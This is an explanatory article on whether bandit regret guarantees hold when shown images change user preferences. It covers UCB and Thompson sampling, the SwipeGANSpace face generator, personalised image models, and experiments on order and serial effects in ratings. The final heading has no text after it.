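# Do bandit regret guarantees protect users whose preferences are changed by the images they are shown?

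## What does a bandit algorithm promise?

A bandit algorithm is a rule for repeatedly choosing among options when nobody knows beforehand how well each one will do. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out at different rates. Websites use these algorithms to pick headlines, advertisements and films, and SwipeGANSpace, an image generator that people steer by swiping, uses one to explore the images it can make. Part of their appeal is that some of them provably lose little, over a long run, compared with someone who knew the best option from the start.

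The usual theorems assume that payoff rates don't change. This is reasonable for slot machines but much less so for a person looking at images, because the images may change what the person likes. If they do, it is not obvious whom the theorems protect, or from what.

### The setting

Suppose an app shows a user one image at a time, in either watercolour (style A) or neon (style B). The user swipes right for "like" and left for "dislike". Each style is an arm, an option the algorithm can choose. The reward is the number the algorithm receives after each choice, here 1 for a right swipe and 0 for a left swipe. The horizon, T, is the number of rounds, so a session of 50 swipes has T = 50.

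*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) lists the assumptions of the basic model. The algorithm observes the reward only for the arm it chose, so when a user swipes on a watercolour, it doesn't learn how they would have received a neon image. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution, and every reward is drawn independently from it. For swipes, this last assumption means that the user's preferences are stationary, so the chance that they like a given style is the same in every round.

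Because the algorithm learns only about what it shows, it has to divide its rounds between exploration (showing a style to find out about it) and exploitation (showing the style that looks best so far). Pure exploitation can settle permanently on the worse style. Suppose the user likes watercolours 75% of the time and neon 50% of the time, and the algorithm shows each style once, then always shows the one with the higher average. With probability 0.25 × 0.5, or 1 in 8, the user dislikes the first watercolour and likes the first neon image. The watercolour average then stays at zero and the neon average stays above zero, so the algorithm shows neon forever.

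### Two procedures

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, avoids this trap by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average reward so far. In each round, it shows the arm with the highest total. The bonus is √(c ln t / N), where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the algorithm has shown that arm, and c is a constant that the designer picks. An arm's bonus shrinks when the algorithm shows that arm and grows slowly when it shows others, so the algorithm eventually returns to every arm.

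Suppose that after 20 swipes, a user has liked style A 9 times in 12 and style B 4 times in 8, and the designer has set c = 0.5. The averages are 0.75 for A and 0.50 for B. The bonus for A is √(0.5 ln 20 / 12), about 0.35, and the bonus for B is √(0.5 ln 20 / 8), about 0.43. Adding each bonus to its average gives scores of 1.10 and 0.93, so the algorithm shows A. (A score can exceed 1 because it is not a probability, and the algorithm uses only the ranking.) After three left swipes in a row on A, its score would fall to 0.92 and B's would rise to 0.94, so the algorithm would switch to B.

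The constant c sets how much the algorithm explores. The best-known version, UCB1, has c = 2 in the notation of *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026). With c = 2, the same 20 swipes give scores of about 1.46 and 1.37, which are closer together than before. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its true mean. It implies that, for a fixed number of showings, the chance that the true value lies above the score is at most 1/t with c = 0.5 and at most 1/t⁴ with c = 2. The regret bounds below apply to algorithms with larger bonuses than the one in the worked example.

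Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933, explores through random draws instead of a bonus. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true rate of liking. In each round it draws one rate per arm from these distributions, shows the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the response. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) gives the standard version for yes-or-no rewards. Each arm starts with a uniform prior, under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After S likes and F dislikes, the arm's distribution is Beta(S + 1, F + 1), a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as the counts grow.

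In the same session, style A has 9 likes and 3 dislikes, so its distribution is Beta(10, 4), with mean 0.71. Style B (neon) has 4 of each, so its distribution is Beta(5, 5), with mean 0.50 and a wider spread. Thompson sampling draws a value from each distribution and shows the style with the higher draw. The draw for B is higher than the draw for A about 13% of the time, which is exactly the probability, given these distributions, that B is the better style.

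### Regret and its rates

Regret is the measure in which the theorems speak. Write μ(a) for the chance that the user likes arm a, and μ* for the highest of these chances. With stationary preferences, the standard regret after T rounds is

R(T) = μ* · T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the arms that the algorithm chose. The first term is the benchmark, the alternative with which regret compares the algorithm: here, showing the best arm every time. The formula uses the chances and not the swipes themselves, so a run of bad luck does not count as regret. If the true chances are 0.75 and 0.50, each neon image costs 0.25 of a like, and the 8 neon images in the session above cost 2 likes in expectation. The difference of 0.25 is the gap between the arms, usually written Δ.

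How regret grows with T matters most. The greedy algorithm that got stuck on neon loses 0.25 every round, so its regret is linear. Regret is sublinear if the average loss per round shrinks to zero as T grows. UCB and Thompson sampling both have sublinear regret, and the theorems that prove this come in two forms.

The first holds the gap between the arms fixed and lets T grow. Regret then grows only like the logarithm of T. For two arms, Agrawal and Goyal quote a UCB1 bound that becomes 8 ln T / Δ plus a small constant, and they prove a bound of order ln T / Δ + 1/Δ³ for Thompson sampling. In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound showing that any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem must, in the long run, have regret of at least a certain multiple of ln T. With chances of 0.75 and 0.50, the multiple is about 1.7.

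The other form makes no assumption about the gap. Regret is worst when the arms are so close that T rounds are barely enough to tell them apart, but far enough apart for the difference to add up. In this worst case, UCB's regret is of order √(KT) up to a logarithmic factor, where K is the number of arms. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a worst-case bound of order √(KT ln T) for Thompson sampling. Slivkins proves that any algorithm has regret of order √(KT) on some problem.

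These rates have very different implications for short and long sessions. For chances of 0.75 and 0.50, the table below compares the UCB1 bound with the losses from choosing by coin toss and from always showing neon.

| Swipes (T) | UCB1 bound on regret | Coin toss | Always neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 126 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 5,000 | 274 | 625 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 443 | 125,000 | 250,000 |

Over a million swipes the guarantee is strong, limiting the loss to 443 likes where coin tossing would lose 125,000. Over 50 swipes it gives no assurance, because it permits ten times the loss that the worst possible behaviour could cause. The bound stays above the loss from showing neon every time until about 870 swipes, and above the loss from coin tossing until about 1,950. UCB1 may still be a good choice for 50 swipes, since actual losses are usually well below the bound.

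The worst-case form is no more help to a casual user. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) prove a version with explicit constants in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, for rewards noisier than swipes. With two arms and the most favourable confidence parameter, it still allows regret of about 224 over 50 rounds and about 59,000 over a million, which is 0.06 per round in the longer case. Without the constants and logarithms, the bound grows as √T, which is about 7 for a session of 50 swipes and 1,000 for a million, so the scale of the loss falls from one like in seven swipes to one in a thousand.

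*Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves a guarantee better suited to short sessions. A mistake is a round in which the algorithm shows an arm other than the best one, and Thompson sampling makes on average at most twice as many mistakes as any other policy would. This holds at every horizon, whether 10 swipes or 10 million. The average is over the prior, so the guarantee covers users who are typical of the algorithm's starting beliefs, not each user separately. The bound is also relative to the best policy, so if even that policy must make many mistakes in 10 swipes, Thompson sampling may make up to twice as many.

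These results all concern how much reward an algorithm collects, not how accurately it estimates what the user likes. An arm whose early rewards are low by chance gets shown less often, so its average has fewer chances to recover. Wang and colleagues show that this makes averages from bandit data too low. Under UCB1, if two arms tie for best, the bias measured in standard errors shrinks extremely slowly, like 1/√(ln T). An algorithm can therefore have very low regret even though its averages are too low to reflect how much the user likes what it shows.

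### Where the proof needs preferences to stand still

The standard proof for UCB shows exactly where it relies on stationarity. Slivkins sets it up with an imaginary reward tape for each style, a strip of T cells. Before the session starts, tosses of that style's biased coin fill the cells with likes and dislikes. The first cell gives the user's response the first time the algorithm shows the style, the second cell gives the response the second time, and so on.

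If the bonus is r = √(2 ln T / N), then by Hoeffding's inequality the average of the first N cells lies within r of the style's true chance μ, except with probability at most 2/T⁴. These probabilities add up to at most 2/T² over all styles and all values of N. So every average the algorithm computes is within r of the true chance in all but a negligible share of sessions.

Suppose that in such a session the algorithm shows neon although watercolour is better. It did so because neon had the higher score. Watercolour's score was at least its true chance, since the bonus covers any error in the average. Neon's score was at most its true chance plus 2r: one r for the error in the average and one for the bonus. Hence

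μ(watercolour) ≤ μ(neon) + 2r, or Δ ≤ 2√(2 ln T / N).

Solving for N gives N ≤ 8 ln T / Δ². Once the algorithm has shown neon more often than that, it will not show neon again. Each showing adds Δ to the regret, so the total regret is at most about 8 ln T / Δ, which is the logarithmic rate. The worst-case rate follows from the same inequality. Arms with a gap below some threshold ε add at most εT regret altogether, and each of the other arms adds at most about 8 ln T / ε. Choosing ε to balance the totals for the two groups gives regret of order √(KT ln T).

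The argument depends on inferring μ from the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average approaches the true mean of the draws, and under stationarity that mean is the user's current chance of liking the style. Without stationarity, the mean can differ from the current chance, but the bonus keeps shrinking as if they were equal. Suppose the user likes watercolours 90% of the time over the first 600 showings and 60% of the time over the next 600. The average is then about 0.75. With c = 0.5 and 2,000 rounds in all, the bonus is about 0.06, so the algorithm treats anything below 0.69 as implausible, although the user's actual chance of liking the next watercolour is 0.60. The definition of regret also depends on stationarity, because μ* · T uses the same chance for every round.

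Thompson sampling makes the same assumption in its Beta distributions, which depend only on the counts of likes and dislikes. Nine likes and three dislikes give Beta(10, 4) in any order, though a person would probably conclude that a user whose three dislikes came last was tiring of the style and that one whose dislikes came first was warming to it. Ignoring the order is correct for a user with stationary preferences.

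Sellke and Valiant's theorem assumes that each arm's score and its whole sequence of responses are fixed before the session begins. The policy decides only which response to uncover next. This assumption is looser than strict stationarity, because the responses within one arm's sequence may follow a pattern. But in this model, showing neon images cannot change how the user responds to watercolours, and which arm counts as best is settled before the first swipe.

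In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) also say that bandit algorithms such as UCB and Thompson sampling, along with their regret guarantees, rely on reward distributions that stay fixed over time. They add that in a recommender system, these distributions are a person's preferences.

### Choosing between two images

Some systems show two images and ask which one the user prefers, which people often find easier than rating an image alone. The branch of bandit theory that studies this setting is called dueling bandits. It usually models choices with the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives every option a hidden score and sets the probability of preferring x to y at 1 / (1 + e^−(score of x − score of y)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities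 unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot reveal whether the user likes both images or neither. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, define the regret of a duel as the best option's score minus the average score of the two options shown. They prove that learning from comparisons can be as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards, up to lower-order terms. Those terms can be large when scores lie far apart, because a comparison with a near-certain outcome provides little information. Here too, the hidden scores stay the same in every round.

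### Two ways for preferences to move

When preferences are not stationary, the chance that the user likes arm a can change from round to round, so we write it as μₜ(a) for round t. What causes the change also matters.

Exogenous drift is change that would have happened whatever the system showed. A user may start to like snow scenes in December, or stop liking neon after a week of headaches. The sequence μ₁(a), μ₂(a), μ₃(a), … may be unknown and erratic, but it is the same whether the algorithm shows neon all day or never.

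Drift is endogenous when the system's own choices cause it, so that μₜ(a) depends on what the user saw before round t. Liu and colleagues give two examples from psychology. In satiation, repetition reduces enjoyment, as when a service keeps recommending the same restaurant, while in sensitisation it increases enjoyment. Showing one arm may also change how much the user enjoys another, for example if a run of neon images makes watercolours look dull.

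The distinction between exogenous and endogenous drift depends on what would have happened otherwise, so a single record of swipes may not reveal it. A user whose right swipes on neon climb from 50% to 70% over a month may have followed a fashion or may have acquired the taste from the app. To find out, one would need to know how the same user, or a comparable one, would have swiped after a month of different images. The distinction also affects the benchmark. Under exogenous drift, the expected number of likes this user would have given to "always show watercolours" does not depend on what the algorithm showed. Under endogenous drift, a month of watercolours would have produced different tastes, so one has to decide whether to count the likes of the user shaped by the algorithm's images, as standard regret does, or of the user watercolours would have shaped, as policy regret does.

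## How does a swipe-driven image generator use a bandit?

In the examples so far, each arm was a style of image. *SwipeGANSpace* (Nakashima, Yang and Baba, 2024) describes a generator that shows one face at a time, and the user says whether it is better than the previous one. Here each arm is an aspect of the face that the bandit can change next, and a second algorithm chooses how far to change it. The reward for an arm therefore also depends on the size of the change and on the previous face. Participants in the system's user study reported that the images had changed what they wanted.

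### From one face to the next

The faces come from StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other, one to make images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. Once trained, StyleGAN turns 512 random numbers into another 512 that encode the style of an image, then turns those into a picture. Each such list of numbers is a point in the latent space, and moving the point changes the picture. Nakashima and colleagues used a version trained on more than 70,000 photographs of faces.

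In *Deep Interactive Evolution*, Bontrager, Lin and colleagues (2018) let users steer GANs by showing them 20 images at a time and breeding the next 20 from the ones they selected. A phone screen has little room for 20 images or a bank of sliders, so a swipe suits it better. But a swipe is only a yes or a no, which is very little information for a search through 512 dimensions.

SwipeGANSpace therefore reduces the latent space to a few directions first. It samples many random points from the space and uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which they vary most. It keeps the top 4, 8 or 16, which tend to make large visible differences, and treats each one as an arm. In the paper's example, a lawyer's avatar changes age in one round and gains glasses in the next. Real directions separate features less cleanly, and one participant who wanted to change only the glasses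 found that other things kept changing too.

Each round has four steps:

1. UCB picks a direction, using the formula from the previous section with the constant c at 0.5. A direction's average reward is the share of its trials in which the user preferred the new face.
2. Bayesian optimisation picks a value along that direction. This is a method for finding the peak of an unknown curve from few measurements: it keeps an estimate of the curve, with error bars, and tries points that look either promising or uncertain. Each direction has its own model.
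3. The system sets every other direction to the best value found so far, and StyleGAN draws the face.
4. The user swipes right to prefer the new face or left to prefer the previous one. The direction that UCB picked receives a reward of 1 for a right swipe and 0 for a left swipe.

A right swipe in this system means that the user prefers the current face to the last one. Users have to choose one even if they dislike both, so a right swipe doesn't necessarily mean they like the face.

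### The simulation and the user study

Nakashima and colleagues first tested the system on simulated users. They drew ten target faces at random from the search space and gave each simulated user one as a fixed goal. FaceNet, a face-recognition network, measured how similar each generated face was to the target, and the simulated user always preferred the more similar one. They compared the system with SimpleBO, which ran Bayesian optimisation without the bandit. With 4 dimensions, the two methods did about equally well. With 8, the bandit version approached the target faster, and with 16 the gap was larger.

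This is reasonable evidence that the bandit helps when there are many directions to search, but it covers only stationary preferences, because each simulated user's ideal face never changed. The simulated users also made no mistakes, and the system was always able to generate their ideal face.

The user study had 14 participants, 13 of them men, aged 18 to 27. Each made an avatar for six jobs: lawyer, teacher, sports instructor, receptionist, library staff and childcare worker. The study randomly matched the six jobs to six conditions, which combined three methods (the bandit version, SimpleBO and random images) with a smaller and a larger search space. The set-up description lists the two spaces as having 4 and 16 dimensions, but the results refer to 4 and 8. Participants could make at most 50 comparisons per avatar. They used PCs and didn't swipe, so the study tested the algorithm but not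 the phone interface.

Participants rated each session on a seven-point scale. The bandit version's median rating for reaching the preferred image efficiently was 2 points above its rivals' in the smaller space and 1 point above in the larger one. It also scored higher for gradually moving the images towards what the participant preferred and, in the smaller space, for satisfaction with the final image. But successive faces were often so alike that participants found them hard to compare, and they took longer over each choice than with random images.

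Each method received only 14 ratings, one per participant, so the ratings can reveal only large and consistent differences. At least 12 of the 14 participants would have to favour the same one of two methods for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Nakashima and colleagues compare medians and distributions without reporting such a test. Each participant also used each method for a different job, and the job seems to have mattered, since participants were happier with the teachers they generated than with the sports instructors. Each pairing of job and method came up only about twice.

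The two tests also gave conflicting results on where the bandit helps. With 4 dimensions, it made no difference in the simulation, but participants rated its advantage largest. The difference may be noise, or the ratings may reflect something other than speed of approach, such as how responsive the system felt. Several participants complained that SimpleBO's images hardly changed.

### What participants wrote about their own taste

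The free-text answers provide the most relevant evidence on shifting preferences. One participant wrote that an image completely unlike the earlier ones "sparked a sort of inspiration in changing my preferences of the avatar". Another had wanted male avatars, but women kept appearing, which changed the participant's preferences a little. As the process continued, those preferences changed back to men.

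If these accounts are accurate, the images changed users' preferences within a session of at most 50 comparisons. In the second account, the change reversed before the session ended, so comparing preferences before and after the session would have missed it.

Nakashima and colleagues view this change favourably. They describe it as inspiration, connect it with research on creativity, and write that their method accommodates it because the bandit keeps reassessing which dimensions matter to the user. This is partly true, but the design limits how well the method can adapt. The average reward gives the first swipe as much weight as the latest, and they suggest weighting recent swipes more heavily in future. The bandit also tracks only how much each dimension matters, not which value the user prefers along it. A participant who wants a man, then a woman, then a man again cares about the same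 dimension throughout, but their preferred value changes. The Bayesian optimisation model misses this change because it fits one fixed preference curve to all the comparisons.

The study didn't measure the drift. Its questionnaire didn't ask whether preferences had changed, so the remarks come from people who happened to mention it, and the paper doesn't report how many did. If two of the 14 did, the share of similar users who would mention it could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. The paper also doesn't identify which of the three methods produced the images that changed people's preferences, so it could have been the random one.

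Before each session, participants in the study described the avatar they had in mind, and more than 75% wanted a lawyer in their 40s. The study did not compare these descriptions with the final images, which would have shown how much the results differed from what participants first wanted, though not why. One participant was satisfied with an image "even though it was different from my initial image". That person may have acquired a new taste, discovered an existing one, or settled for an image the system offered.

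One participant wrote that in the sessions that felt efficient, "the output after that was almost determined by the first selected image". Nakashima and colleagues interpret this as a lack of variety in the images. The search procedure can produce the same effect when the user's taste is fixed, so the remark does not establish that the first image shaped that taste. Suppose a user scores a young clean-shaven face at 2, an old bearded one at 3, and the two mixed combinations at 1. If a system starts from the young clean-shaven face and changes one direction at a time, adding either age or a beard lowers the score. The system returns to the starting point after each failure and never shows the old bearded face, which the user would have liked best.

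### Does UCB's guarantee cover this system?

The bandit's regret guarantee does not apply to SwipeGANSpace, even for a user whose taste never changes. The guarantee requires an arm's rewards to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and SwipeGANSpace breaks this assumption in three ways.

Every reward depends on the previous image. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user prefers a given face to the previous one 88% of the time if the previous one scored 2 points lower, but only 12% of the time if it scored 2 points higher.

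Comparing each face with the previous one, even if the user rejected it, can credit the wrong arm. Suppose a user's ideal lawyer is 45 and wears glasses. A face starts with 10 points and loses 1 for every five years its age is off and 6 if it has no glasses. The best face so far is 40 with glasses, which scores 9. The system tries removing the glasses, which scores 3, and the user swipes left. Next the system picks the age direction. It holds the other directions at their best values, so it puts the glasses back and tries a face of 30, which scores 7. Since 7 beats 3, the user swipes right and the age direction earns a reward of 1, even though 30 is further from the ideal age than 40. If the system also adds this comparison to its age model, the model will rate 30 above 40. Participants noticed something like this, and one found it irritating that a rejected image became the standard for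 the next comparison.

Second, the other directions keep changing. Adding a beard may improve a 50-year-old face but spoil a 20-year-old one, so the value of exploring the beard direction depends on the current position along the age direction. The same arm can therefore have a different expected reward at round 45 than at round 5.

Finally, rewards fall as the search succeeds. While the age is wrong, many of the proposed changes improve it, so the user often swipes right. Once the age is right, a new value is either worse than the last or so similar that the user is guessing, and the chance of a right swipe drops to about a half or less. The average reward falls more slowly. If a direction wins its first 8 comparisons and half of the next 8, its average is still 0.75, although its current chance of winning is 0.5. The user's taste hasn't changed, but the algorithm receives the same rewards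 as it would if the user were losing interest in age.

The benchmark suits this system no better than the assumptions do. Playing the best arm in every round would mean spending all 50 comparisons on one direction, such as age, and never changing the glasses or the hair. Few users would care how the system compares with that. Total reward is also a poor measure of the result. A session that approaches the ideal face in 50 small steps can earn a right swipe at every step, while a session that reaches it at the second step cannot earn another right swipe until it has shown a worse face.

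*Generator-Mediated Bandits* (2025) partly addresses these problems by adapting Thompson sampling to systems in which a generative model stands between the algorithm's choice and what the user sees. Its main application is health messages on phones, but it also mentions AI-generated images in marketing. The reward depends on the generator's output and the context, not on the arm alone. A designer could include the previous image in that context, which would account for that image's effect on the reward but not for changes in the user.

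UCB may still be a good choice for SwipeGANSpace, but the support for using it comes from the simulation rather than the regret theorem. The bandit version did better than its rival with 8 and 16 dimensions, even though all three departures were present.

### Is the exploration constant large enough?

Even if the rewards met the assumptions, the theorem would still require a large enough exploration bonus, and SwipeGANSpace's constant is exactly on the boundary. Later proofs require less than UCB1's c = 2. In the notation used here, those in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) need c above 1 in the simple version and above 1/2 in the refined one. Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui show what happens at smaller values of c in *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (2011).

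| Constant c | Regret when rewards are stationary |
|---|---|
| 2 (UCB1) | Logarithmic in T |
| Any value above 0.5 | Logarithmic in T |
| 0.5 (SwipeGANSpace) | Slower than any fixed power of T, but outside the logarithmic theorem |
| 0.25 | Roughly √T on the hardest problems |

The published condition is a strict inequality, so a value of exactly 0.5 just fails it. Nakashima and colleagues chose 0.5 because it balanced exploration and exploitation well in their experiments, which is a sensible way to choose for sessions of 50 comparisons. According to *Robustness of Anytime Bandit Policies* (2011), even over horizons of up to 100 million rounds, the faster growth in regret shows up only at constants noticeably below 0.5.

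The short session matters far more. With 16 directions and 50 comparisons, the system can try each direction about three times on average. The bonus for a direction with three trials is about 0.8 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, so the system can separate only directions with very different records. With 4 directions, each gets about 12 trials, and the bonus falls to 0.4. The regret bound was already too loose to be useful for 50 rounds with two arms, and more arms make it looser.

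### Personalised image generators in 2025 and 2026

SwipeGANSpace is a research prototype built on a GAN. The field has since moved to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. SwipeGANSpace's closest successor is MultiBO, presented in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026). The user gets as close as possible to the desired image with a text prompt, then repeatedly picks the best of a set of variants. Bayesian optimisation, rather than a bandit, proposes each new set, and the authors plan for about 50 questions. They assume that the user has one image in mind and is most satisfied by that image. In their experiments, a person picked the target beforehand, as Bontrager and colleagues' volunteers had done eight years earlier.

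Bandits are still used to choose among images, but often for a whole audience at once. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a system that picks the frame most likely to engage viewers across a platform. Its designers preferred Thompson sampling to UCB because feedback arrives late. Until it arrives, UCB shows every viewer the same frame, while Thompson sampling shows several because it chooses using random draws. A change in one viewer's taste hardly affects such a system, because it doesn't estimate individual tastes.

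Image generators now commonly tailor images to individual users through a preference profile learned from their past choices. When Midjourney, a commercial image generator, introduced personalisation, users first had to supply at least 200 ratings or likes, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. Version 7 required a profile, according to niji・journey's *How do I enable Personalization?*, and Midjourney said in its version 8 announcement that version 7 profiles would carry over. A profile can therefore outlast the model for which the user created it. Google made personalised images in its Gemini app free for eligible US users in June 2026, with privacy controls for Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, according to *Google Brings Free Personalized Gemini AI Images to Millions of Users* (Abdullahi, 2026).

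*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes PAT, a method that scores every image on 50 shared visual dimensions and gives each user a profile of 50 weights, one per dimension. PAT uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit the weights to the user's past choices between pairs of images. It then adjusts the initial noise of a diffusion model so that the resulting image scores highly under those weights. PAT therefore exploits the fitted profile but does not explore as a bandit would.

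Tested on 631 real users, PAT predicted about 77% of the choices it hadn't seen, compared with about 70% when all users shared the same weights. A fixed profile therefore captures something about individual taste. But the 77% is an average over three different ways of splitting each user's choices into training and test sets. These splits can't all follow the order in time, so the result doesn't establish how well last month's choices predict this month's. GPT-5.5 also judged which of two generated images better fitted a user's recorded preferences, and it chose PAT's over the unpersonalised generator's 63% of the time. The users never saw these images, so the experiment couldn't show whether seeing them would have changed their preferences.

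*PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) is unusual in addressing change over time at all. It gives a multimodal language model, which can read images as well as text, between 6 and 14 images that a user has liked or disliked. It then uses the model's internal activity to extract one set of numbers for the user's stable traits and another for likes and dislikes that depend more on context. Both sets, together with a liked image, guide a diffusion model.

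Most of the training data came from about 50,000 simulated users, played by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was told to treat its assigned preferences as "stable and consistent". PrefGen's preference classifier picked the preferred of two images 98.7% of the time for simulated users but only 53.1% of the time for real ones, where chance is 50%. Human experts reached only 57.6% on the real users, so much of the difficulty lies in the data. Real people's choices may be noisy, may depend on things the earlier images don't reveal, or may shift, and we can't tell from the accuracy figures which of these explanations is right.

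In an appendix, Mo and colleagues deal with changing taste by dividing a user's history into a series of short windows, within which preferences are roughly stable. They demonstrate this for one user whose favoured colours shift over time. When they give PrefGen the same prompt, "a beautiful landscape", with different windows of the history, the colours and mood of the landscapes follow the shift. They conclude that PrefGen can model preferences that vary over time.

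One example supports only the conclusion that PrefGen's output changes when its input does. The windows let PrefGen follow a change in preference after the user's choices reveal it, but it has no model of what caused the change. If PrefGen's own bluish landscapes had led the user to prefer blue, the next window would contain more liked blue images, and PrefGen would respond as it would if the preference had come from somewhere else.

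## Do people's preferences change with what they are shown?

The remarks from SwipeGANSpace's users suggest that images can change what people want, but nobody measured the change. Controlled experiments, which provide firmer evidence, show that the response to one image can depend slightly on the image before it, and that people can come to like a face because they believe they chose it. Evidence of changes that last for weeks is scarcer, and most of it concerns advertisements and politics.

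### A direct test with comic strips

Liu and colleagues tested the stationarity assumption, using comic strips as arms. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks. Each person read 50 comics in under half an hour and rated each from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series, one per genre: family, office, gags, conservative politics and liberal politics.

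Of the 360 people who finished, 316 passed the attention checks. For most of them, either a bandit algorithm picked the genres or they picked for themselves. The test of stationarity uses the other 78, who all saw the same 50 comics. Forty saw the genres in rotation (the cyclic order), and 38 saw ten comics from one genre, then ten from the next, and so on (the blocked order). Within each genre, the comics came in the same sequence for everyone. If preferences are stationary, both groups should therefore give each genre about the same average rating.

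The table shows each genre's average in the cyclic order minus its average in the blocked order.

| Genre | All 78 readers | 33 daily comic readers | 45 less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal politics | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |
| Conservative politics | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gags | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |

Liu and colleagues report that the differences for all 78 readers are significant in the first three genres. They accept a 10% risk of at least one false alarm across the five tests. At the more usual 5%, only the two political genres would be significant.

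The evidence is also weaker than the published tests suggest. The confidence intervals treat the ten ratings that one person gave a genre as if they were independent. Some people rate everything generously, so ten ratings from one person carry less information than one rating from each of ten people. The paper describes a significance test that would avoid this problem by shuffling whole participants between the groups, but the reported p-values are close to what the narrow intervals imply.

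Ratings across 50 comics totaled 316.5 on average in the cyclic order and 301.6 in the blocked order. The published ranges suggest that individual totals had a standard deviation of about 50. If so, two groups of this size would differ by 15 points or more about one time in five by chance. By the same rough calculation, the difference of 0.57 for liberal politics is suggestive but not conclusive.

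Daily readers preferred the blocked order in every genre, and the others preferred the cyclic order. Liu and colleagues suggest that occasional readers may want variety because they are still exploring, or that the two kinds of reader tire of repetition at different rates. If so, a bandit that assumed everyone gets bored at the same rate would be wrong about many users. But only 17 daily readers saw the cyclic order and 16 the blocked one. A few generous raters in one of these groups would raise its averages in all five genres, which is the pattern in the table.

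A firmly established order effect would show that the chance of liking a comic depends on more than its genre, which is enough to violate the assumption behind the regret guarantees, but it would not prove that anyone's taste had changed. Tiredness could produce the same effect. If people rated everything lower towards the end, the blocked order would favour the genre shown first over the one shown last, whatever readers thought of either. Liu and colleagues mention boredom as a possible influence, since few people read 50 comics in one sitting. Each comic also had different neighbours in the two orders, which could affect its rating because a joke may seem weaker after a better one.

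### One face after another

Experiments on faces come closer to swiping on a dating app. In *Love at second sight* (Taubert, Van der Burg and Alais, 2016), sixteen women saw men's profile pictures for 0.3 seconds each and pressed a key for "attractive" or "unattractive". Each woman judged 30 pictures ten times in random order. She was more likely to call a face attractive if the previous face was one she usually found attractive. The face two places back had a weaker effect in the same direction.

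Taubert and colleagues also checked whether the *next* face predicted the current judgment. A face that a participant hasn't seen yet can't influence her, so a clear effect would have meant the method was flawed. They found no significant effect. Most of the women probably showed the pull from the previous face, since its average size was about equal to its standard deviation across participants. The pull stayed about as strong through all ten blocks of the session, even as the faces became familiar.

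In a second experiment, another 16 women judged 60 pictures, half of them upside down. Turning a face upside down disrupts much of how people perceive it, but they can still repeat their previous response. An attractive face raised the share of "attractive" judgments for the next face by about 9 percentage points when the two had the same orientation, and by about 4 points when their orientations differed. Taubert and colleagues conclude that perception contributes to the effect, and that people probably also tend to repeat their last response, especially when a face is hard to judge.

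An effect of this size would make an arm's observed reward depend on the images shown just before it. If a user likes a style half the time on average, and the 9-point difference is split evenly around that average, the style gets a right swipe about 54.5% of the time after an attractive image and 45.5% of the time after an unattractive one. An algorithm that repeats a well-liked style would get slightly more reward from it than one that alternates it with poor images, even though the user's taste is the same in both cases.

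Xia, Leib and Whitney (2016) report a similar effect in *Serial dependence in the perception of attractiveness*. Ratings of a face were pulled towards the attractiveness of faces seen up to 6 seconds earlier. To rule out a habit of repeating responses, they had each participant rate the images twice in different random orders, then used the previous face's rating from one run to predict the current face's rating in the other. Kramer and Jones, in *Sequential Effects in Facial Attractiveness Judgments Using Cross-Classified Models*, point out that this analysis pooled the ratings without separating them by participant, which can create a trend that no individual shows or hide one that individuals do show.

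The pull depends on the kind of image and on how long people see it. Alais, Rhodes and Van der Burg, in *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts* (2016), mixed male and female faces and found the pull only between consecutive faces of the same sex. It was present when faces appeared for 0.056 seconds, grew with display time up to 0.25 seconds, and stayed level up to one second. Kim, Burr and Alais, in *Attraction to the recent past in aesthetic judgments* (2019), found the same kind of pull in ratings of landscape and still-life paintings, so it isn't limited to faces.

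The pull from the previous face can also be very small. Kok, Taubert and colleagues (2017), in *Face familiarity promotes stable identity recognition*, had 21 people rate faces from 0 to 200. The average rating was 84.1 after an attractive face and 80.7 after an unattractive one, a difference of less than 2% of the scale. Participants who had learned some of the faces well beforehand showed no pull for those faces. Kok and colleagues added this analysis after seeing how much participants differed in their ability to learn faces, so the finding needs repeating. If it is right, the pull may be weaker for users who are refining an avatar they already know well.

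### Perception or habit?

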